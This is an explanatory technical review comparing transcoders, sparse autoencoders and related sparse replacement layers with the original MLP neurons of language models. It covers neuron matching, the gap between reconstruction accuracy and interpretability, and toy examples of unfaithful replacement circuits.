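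This is probably the strongest evidence against reading the unmatched features as steps in the layer's own computation. They are active on these tokens and improve the reconstruction, but their responses to small input changes have little to do with the original layer's. However, the measure relies on a Jacobian, which doesn't include the jump a JumpReLU feature can make from zero to a large value when the input crosses its threshold. A feature that works mainly by switching on when a phrase appears could therefore make a real contribution and still score badly. The researchers note that they didn't test whether the transcoder and the MLP also respond similarly to larger interventions.

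### How far training moves a feature

As the tests with random parts showed, the unmatched features of a TopK transcoder tend to stay near their random starting directions, while most active JumpReLU features move far from theirs. In the JumpReLU run, this is true whether or not a feature matches a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same starting scale for that run and the TopK runs, so scale alone can't explain the difference. This agrees with the results from different seeds, where JumpReLU also produced many stable features that don't copy any neuron.

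The researchers then initialized some TopK transcoders with neuron directions plus a little noise, instead of random directions. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. The share whose decoder passed the same threshold rose from 12 to 93 percent, even though the decoders started at zero. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner.

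The training objective therefore barely distinguishes between quite different sets of features. If most features lie near neuron directions in one run and far from them in another, and both runs fit the layer about equally well, a good fit is not evidence for either set. The number of neuron features also depends partly on where training starts. But even in a run that started from neurons, about 69 percent of the features didn't count as neuron features under the stricter rule of 0.6 on both sides.

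### The neurons that add numbers

Researchers already know which neurons matter for some arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP in layer 18. These neurons fall into clusters with different periods. A cluster with period 10 responds the same way to 4, 14 and 24, so it tracks the last digit of the sum, and one with period 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even.

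Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in a published transcoder with 131,000 features. They selected the 87 features that write most strongly to the part of the output space used by the 28 neurons. Of these, 63 had a decoder similarity above 0.7 to one of the neurons, and they were active on much the same pairs of numbers as their neurons. The researchers then subtracted different groups from the layer's output and measured how often the model still added correctly:

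| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 features that match a neuron well | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing the 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder has captured the mechanism. Most of these features resemble neurons that researchers could have found without the transcoder.

The other 24 features are harder to explain. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that removing them alone had no noticeable effect, and consider them a product of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. They seem to act as a backup when the main features are removed, even though only ten of them are active on the addition prompts. They may still be a product of training, since they could be repeating part of what the neurons do, but the ablation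 results don't justify ignoring them.

Features that track position within a line of text show a similar overlap with neurons, at least in the clearest cases. Of the eight cleanest such features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the activity of a single neuron. A looser filter applied to all layers found 142 candidates, of which only 27 were neuron features.

### Three neurons and the word "red"

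In one case, a transcoder seems to separate a concept that the neurons mix with others. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" and asked for a translation. Three relevant neurons were active in layer 22, but none of them stands for red alone. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", neuron 7405 to many colours and the word "color", and neuron 10102 to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

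A TopK transcoder for the same layer had features whose strongest texts all contained "red". The decoder of one of them, feature 28197, was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors:

0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

The two neurons with small weights respond to the letter R and to similar-sounding words like "rig" and "rip". The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature's decoder, versus 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The combination makes sense because a colour neuron can help distinguish "red" from "transparent", and neurons for spelling or sound can help distinguish "red" from other colours.

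A sparse layer is supposed to resolve polysemantic neurons in this way. But this is a single example from an older transcoder, and another transcoder for the same model did not resolve the polysemanticity. The Gemma Scope features in the traced circuit all matched one of the three neurons, and one of those features still responded to both "red" and "transparent".

Such combinations seem to be common. When a feature in another TopK transcoder for this layer was active, the neuron it most resembled was one of the 128 strongest in 64 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent by chance. Many features therefore seem to select part of a neuron's activity. But that part may not be a concept, and later layers may not use it separately from the rest.

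### Features that match no neuron

Ye and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of a transcoder for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with the output vectors of the original neurons. For 66 percent of the transcoder's 16,384 features, no neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more, and only 3.2 percent had a match above 0.9. These results seem at first to contradict the finding that neuron features are so prominent.

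The two results are compatible, because Ye and colleagues counted features, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski counted activations to get their figures above 50 percent. In both studies, most features don't copy a neuron. The few that copy one fire much more often. Ye and colleagues also used a much stricter threshold for a match and studied a layer halfway through the model, where features that copy a neuron may be less common than in later layers.

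The comparison may also have missed some matches, because its formula uses the highest cosine similarity rather than the largest absolute value. A feature that copies the negative half of a neuron has a similarity near −1 to that neuron's output vector, so it could be counted as unmatched. This could affect many features, since strong positive and negative activations are about equally common in gated layers.

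Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unmatched features. A transcoder may have split polysemantic neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the original layer doesn't have. They had a person rate samples of 50 features. Among unmatched transcoder features, 14 were conceptual and 6 superficial, although the published counts add up to only 43. Among features that closely match a neuron, 16 were conceptual and 7 superficial. Unmatched features are about as likely to be readable as matched ones, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a sparse layer can also find readable patterns in a network with random weights.

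Specific examples, such as the "red" features and the word-pair features, suggest that features with no counterpart among single neurons are real concepts. There is broader evidence that these unmatched features are products of training. In TopK transcoders, most of them don't recur across training runs and stay close to their random starting directions, and in Gemma Scope transcoders they contribute almost nothing to matching the original layer's Jacobian. It is therefore reasonable to treat an unmatched feature in a TopK transcoder as a description of the text until an intervention or a second training run supports it.

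For JumpReLU transcoders the question is more open, because tens of thousands of their unmatched features do recur. Those features could be combinations of neurons that the model uses, or patterns in the text that this kind of training reliably finds. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the "red" and word-pair concepts as the transcoder does. Their main results come from base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text, and they did not systematically collect human ratings. The most useful next test would be to measure how the recurring JumpReLU features affect the model's predictions, separately from those that copy neurons.

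## Reconstruction accuracy and interpretability

Many transcoder features improve the reconstruction of a layer's output but do not respond to small input changes as the layer does, so an accurate replacement can be a poor guide to how the layer works. An accurate replacement can also be hard to interpret. The original MLP layer reproduces its own output perfectly, yet many of its neurons make little sense to people. A replacement can also have interpretable units and still reproduce very little of the original layer's output. Published measurements include examples of each case.

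### The loss with SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders

Paulo and colleagues measured replacement loss for the same kinds of sparse layer whose features they scored for interpretability. They put each layer into its model, ran 500,000 tokens of web text through it, and recorded the percentage increase in the model's cross-entropy. In the table, the score is the average of detection and fuzzing, and each cell lists values for the SAE, transcoder and skip transcoder in that order.

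| Model and K | Increase in loss (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, K = 32 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 | 72.4 / 82.1 / 83.7 |
| Pythia-160M, K = 64 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 | 69.5 / 80.6 / 84.0 |
| Pythia-410M, K = 32 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 | 75.6 / – / 86.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, K = 32 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 | 74.5 / – / 82.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, K = 32 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 | 78.2 / – / 82.1 |

The skip transcoder has the lowest loss and the highest score in every row. Its loss is lower than the SAE's even though it has to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, while the SAE receives that output and only has to compress it.

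But a large gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily come with a large gain in interpretability score. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder's loss is a third of the SAE's, but its score is only 4 points higher. On Pythia-410M, its loss is only about an eighth lower, but its score is 11 points higher.

The plain transcoder gives clearer evidence that features can be more interpretable without more accurate reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, its loss is higher than the SAE's at both values of K, yet its features score 10 to 11 points better. The small difference in loss at K = 32 may be noise, because the transcoder's loss rises when K doubles, and extra active features should lower it. But even if the two losses were equal, reconstruction accuracy couldn't explain the gap in scores.

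Within one design, higher accuracy can also come with lower interpretability. Doubling K lowered the loss of both the SAE and the skip transcoder, but the SAE's interpretability score fell by 3 points while the skip transcoder's did not fall.

Some of the skip transcoder's accuracy comes from its linear path, which has no features to label, but these numbers don't show how much. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the trained path with a linear approximation of the MLP layer, but leave that to later work. If a linear map alone reached nearly the same loss, the skip transcoder's low loss would be weak evidence about its features.

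### The accuracy of Mixtures of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues trained 60 sparse layers for GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and replaced one MLP layer at a time. At every K, the MxD had a lower replacement loss than the transcoder and the skip transcoder. The gap was widest at small K, because the MxD's loss hardly depended on K. At the smallest values of K, the MxD's reconstruction error relative to the size of the original output was up to ten times smaller than the transcoder's. The MxD showed the same advantage at small K in another 48 sparse layers trained at other depths.

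The researchers also compared generated text by having the original model continue the first four words of 512 web texts for 32 tokens, then repeating this with one MLP layer replaced. The test is severe because one changed token can alter everything after it. The MxD's continuations matched the original's far more often than the other designs' did. For the prompt "Earlier this month, I", Pythia-410M generated text about a new television episode. It produced the same words with the MxD, but text about a video game with the transcoder and about a soundtrack with the skip transcoder. In the printed portions of the first eight Pythia-410M continuations, the MxD's text is identical to the original in seven cases, the transcoder's in three and the skip transcoder's in one.

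The interpretability results differ little by comparison. Experts did about as well as transcoder features in probing and steering, though the probes ignored the TopK step and the steering judges never saw what activates an expert. Oldfield and colleagues also show the tokens that activate the first nine experts in two models, at six levels of activation. They found experts for punctuation, names, months and online games, and call the specialisation moderate. They didn't run detection or fuzzing on the experts, so the experts have no score to compare with the skip transcoder's.

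Much of the MxD's accuracy seems to come from its dense hidden layer. On three of the models, using the original layer's activation function instead of ReLU cut the error by up to half. On Llama-3.2-3B, giving the hidden layer the same gated form as the original layer made the error almost ten times smaller. A related design with low-rank experts was less accurate than the MxD, but still far more accurate than transcoders.

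A Mixture of Decoders (MxD) is accurate partly because it copies the original layer's architecture, including thousands of dense hidden units that nobody tries to interpret. Its accuracy makes it a good drop-in replacement for the MLP layer, but is weaker evidence that its experts are the layer's real parts.

### Readable neurons that explain a sixth of the variance

The clearest separation between accuracy and readability comes from the original neurons. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the MLP layer's output each set of units explains, along with its automated interpretability score:

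| Units | Gemma-2-2B, variance explained | Score | Llama-3.1-8B, variance explained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 100% | 0.710 | 100% | 0.751 |
| Ten largest neurons per token | 16.0% | 0.772 | 23.8% | 0.807 |
| SAE | 69.9% | 0.782 | 59.4% | 0.817 |
| Transcoder | 63.7% | 0.790 | – | – |

On both models, the units with perfect reconstruction have the lowest automated interpretability scores. Keeping only ten neurons per token on Gemma leaves 84 percent of the variance unexplained but raises the score by 0.062. This brings the score within 0.018 of that of a transcoder that explains four times as much variance. When Ye and colleagues kept more neurons, probing scores rose and automated scores fell. The automated test is coarse, so a gap of 0.018 means little, but it would have to be very coarse to miss a strong link between reconstruction accuracy and interpretability.

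Such results are possible because automated description scores depend on when a unit fires, which the encoder determines, while reconstruction error also depends on the decoder. A good description score is therefore no evidence that a layer is accurate. Suppose features A and B in the toy transcoder swapped their decoder vectors. Every activation, label and score would stay the same, but the output for "kowski" would change from (0.5, 3) to (1.5, 1). Since the original layer returns (1, 3), the squared error would rise from 0.25 to 4.25.

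### Why reconstruction error and replacement loss disagree

Which layer counts as more accurate can depend on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models by keeping only the strongest neurons in each MLP layer. On Gemma 3 4B the result was very poor at first, with more than 100 percent of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always returning the average output. They think the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer. They then trained a linear correction of the pruned output y:

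ŷ = Wy + b

The square matrix W starts as the identity. Since y is a sum of neurons' output vectors, multiplying it by W replaces each neuron's vector vᵢ with Wvᵢ. The correction doesn't affect which inputs make a neuron fire.

With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than with transcoders, but the reconstruction error was still higher. This pattern held across several models. Adding a linear path from the layer's input reduced the reconstruction error, bringing it below the transcoders' in the cross-model comparison, but didn't improve the KL divergence.

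The two measures can disagree because they weight errors differently. If e is a small error in the layer's output, then approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀHe

where the matrix H describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to each direction. The squared error, eᵀe, treats all directions alike. In the toy case, suppose the first output entry hardly matters to later layers, so that H has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The true output is (1, 3).

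| Replacement's output | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 1 | 0.005 |
| (1, 2.5) | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The second replacement has a quarter of the squared error but changes the predictions 25 times as much.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure that transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But their comparison favours the neurons, because they trained the matrix W partly to lower the KL divergence and did not correct the transcoders in the same way. A fairer test would train the same kind of matrix for both. The result still shows that a layer can predict better even when it reconstructs less accurately, so low reconstruction error alone is not a reason to prefer one set of units over another.

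### What the unexplained remainder can hide

The original output is the sum of the sparse layer's feature contributions, its offset and an error vector. Researchers who trace computations often keep the error vector as a separate item, which the Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* calls the "error node". For the Gemma-2-2B transcoder in the table above, the error vector accounts for 36 percent of the variance. Paulo and colleagues compare it to dark matter because it may contain features that the sparse layer hasn't captured.

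A replacement can explain nearly all of the variance in a layer's output and still miss many features. Suppose the output has an average squared distance of 100 from its mean, and one real feature adds a vector with a squared length of 50 on one token in 100,000. That feature is important whenever it fires, but it accounts for only 0.0005 percent of the variance. A replacement that explains 99 percent of the variance could miss about 2,000 such features. Replacement loss is also an average over tokens, so it too gives little weight to rare features.

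Tests with known answers suggest that, in practice, a model can reconstruct its target accurately and still miss many of the underlying features or neurons. SAEs on synthetic data explained about 71 percent of the variance, but most types found fewer than a tenth of the true features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's full-width dense copy of a Gemma 3 4B layer left 2.3 percent of the variance unexplained, but more than a quarter of the original neurons had no close match in it.

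### Replacing one layer or all of them

A 1 percent increase in loss is hard to interpret without a baseline for how much the loss rises when the layer is removed. One MLP layer adds only a little to what the residual stream already carries, so the model may predict fairly well without it. If fixing the layer's output at its average raises the loss by 3 percent, a replacement that raises it by 1 percent has recovered only two thirds of the layer's contribution. Paulo and colleagues report the increases without such a baseline.

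Replacing every layer is much harder than replacing one, because each replacement is trained on the original model's activations but receives inputs that earlier replacements have altered. The losses for skip transcoders and MxDs come from replacing one layer at a time, so they don't measure how errors would accumulate across layers.

Draye and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders covering all the MLP layers of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70 to 80 percent of the variance and have a replacement score of about 0.8. The replacement score is the share of the traced influence on a prediction that passes through features rather than error vectors, so about a fifth of that influence passes through unlabeled error vectors. Researchers usually add the error vectors back when they trace a prediction. This makes the traced model give exactly the original answer, so the match is not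 evidence that the features explain it.

Draye and colleagues note that reconstruction error is only a proxy for the replacement score. They tried training for the score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### When accuracy is necessary

Oldfield and colleagues argue that an inaccurate layer may have missed something important. They are right about claims that cover a whole layer, since nobody can list the concepts a layer works with from a copy that misses a third of its output. Claims about a single unit are different, because each of the ten neurons that Ye and colleagues keep on a token is a real part of the MLP layer, even though the ten together explain only 16 percent of the variance.

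Oldfield and colleagues also call an accurate reconstruction "some evidence" that the layer's parts together emulate the original faithfully. This evidence is weaker when the replacement has a more flexible design, because it then has more ways to reach the right output. Two small models with known mechanisms show how a replacement can be accurate and readable yet work differently from the original.

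### A transcoder that memorises an answer

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that returns the absolute value of each input entry. It needs two ReLU neurons per entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made about 5 percent of the training inputs the same vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and writes p:

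p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The input p now activates one feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The feature is easy to label and its output is correct, but the transcoder has memorised an answer that the original layer computes without treating p specially.

The feature and the original layer respond differently when the input changes slightly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature correctly returns 1 for each of the first three entries of p. If the first input entry rises to 1.1, the original layer returns (1.1, 1, 1) for those entries, but the feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

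Adding a penalty for differences between the two layers' Jacobians largely removed the memorised feature. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where superposition may blur the original layer's Jacobian. The example is relevant to language models because their training text also repeats some passages word for word, such as software licences.

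### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more room to diverge, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a hand-built model. It receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

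e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the inputs (1, −1, −1, 1), e and h are 1, f and g are 0, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure none of its second-layer features fired. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of these each represented one input with the answer "true" and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. One such feature could be ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), which is 1 for (1, −1, −1, 1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs.

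The original model can't produce the correct answer when the connection between its two layers is blocked, but someone reading this transcoder would conclude that the model computes the answer directly from the inputs. When the researchers instead trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one learned features that read e, f, g and h.

A commenter asked for inputs on which the copy gives a different answer from the original. One example uses four features of the form above, one for each "true" input. At a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original model has e = 2 and i = 1, but all four features are 0. The trained transcoder has other features too and might respond differently, but it was trained to match the original only on the 16 training inputs.

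Lange and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty, which is smaller for extra decoder vectors than for extra features. They propose taking the norm of each of a feature's decoder vectors and summing them, instead of taking one norm of all the vectors together, but hadn't tested this. Another commenter had tried it on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, so this part of the penalty may not be the main cause.

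The evidence from language models is suggestive. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. On several dozen prompts for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the traced influence in a cross-layer transcoder came from features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the traced influence grew steadily from layer to layer.

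One of those prompts was the MIT software licence, where the model predicts "sell" after a list of other verbs. Separate transcoders contained features in late layers for present-tense verbs in lists. Weakening these features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence. The features fired as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose features suggested the model had simply memorised the text.

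The model probably uses something like these features, since steering them changed its predictions on text it couldn't have memorised. But the two kinds of transcoder came from different training projects, so the gap may be specific to this cross-layer transcoder. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may rely on memory here, and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the separate transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski's measurements are consistent with the suspicion that cross-layer transcoders skip steps. In two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any original neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

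Neither accuracy nor readability can settle which account of the licence is right. A more direct test is to block the path from the supposed intermediate step to the later layer in the original model. If the prediction depends on that step, blocking the path should change the prediction.
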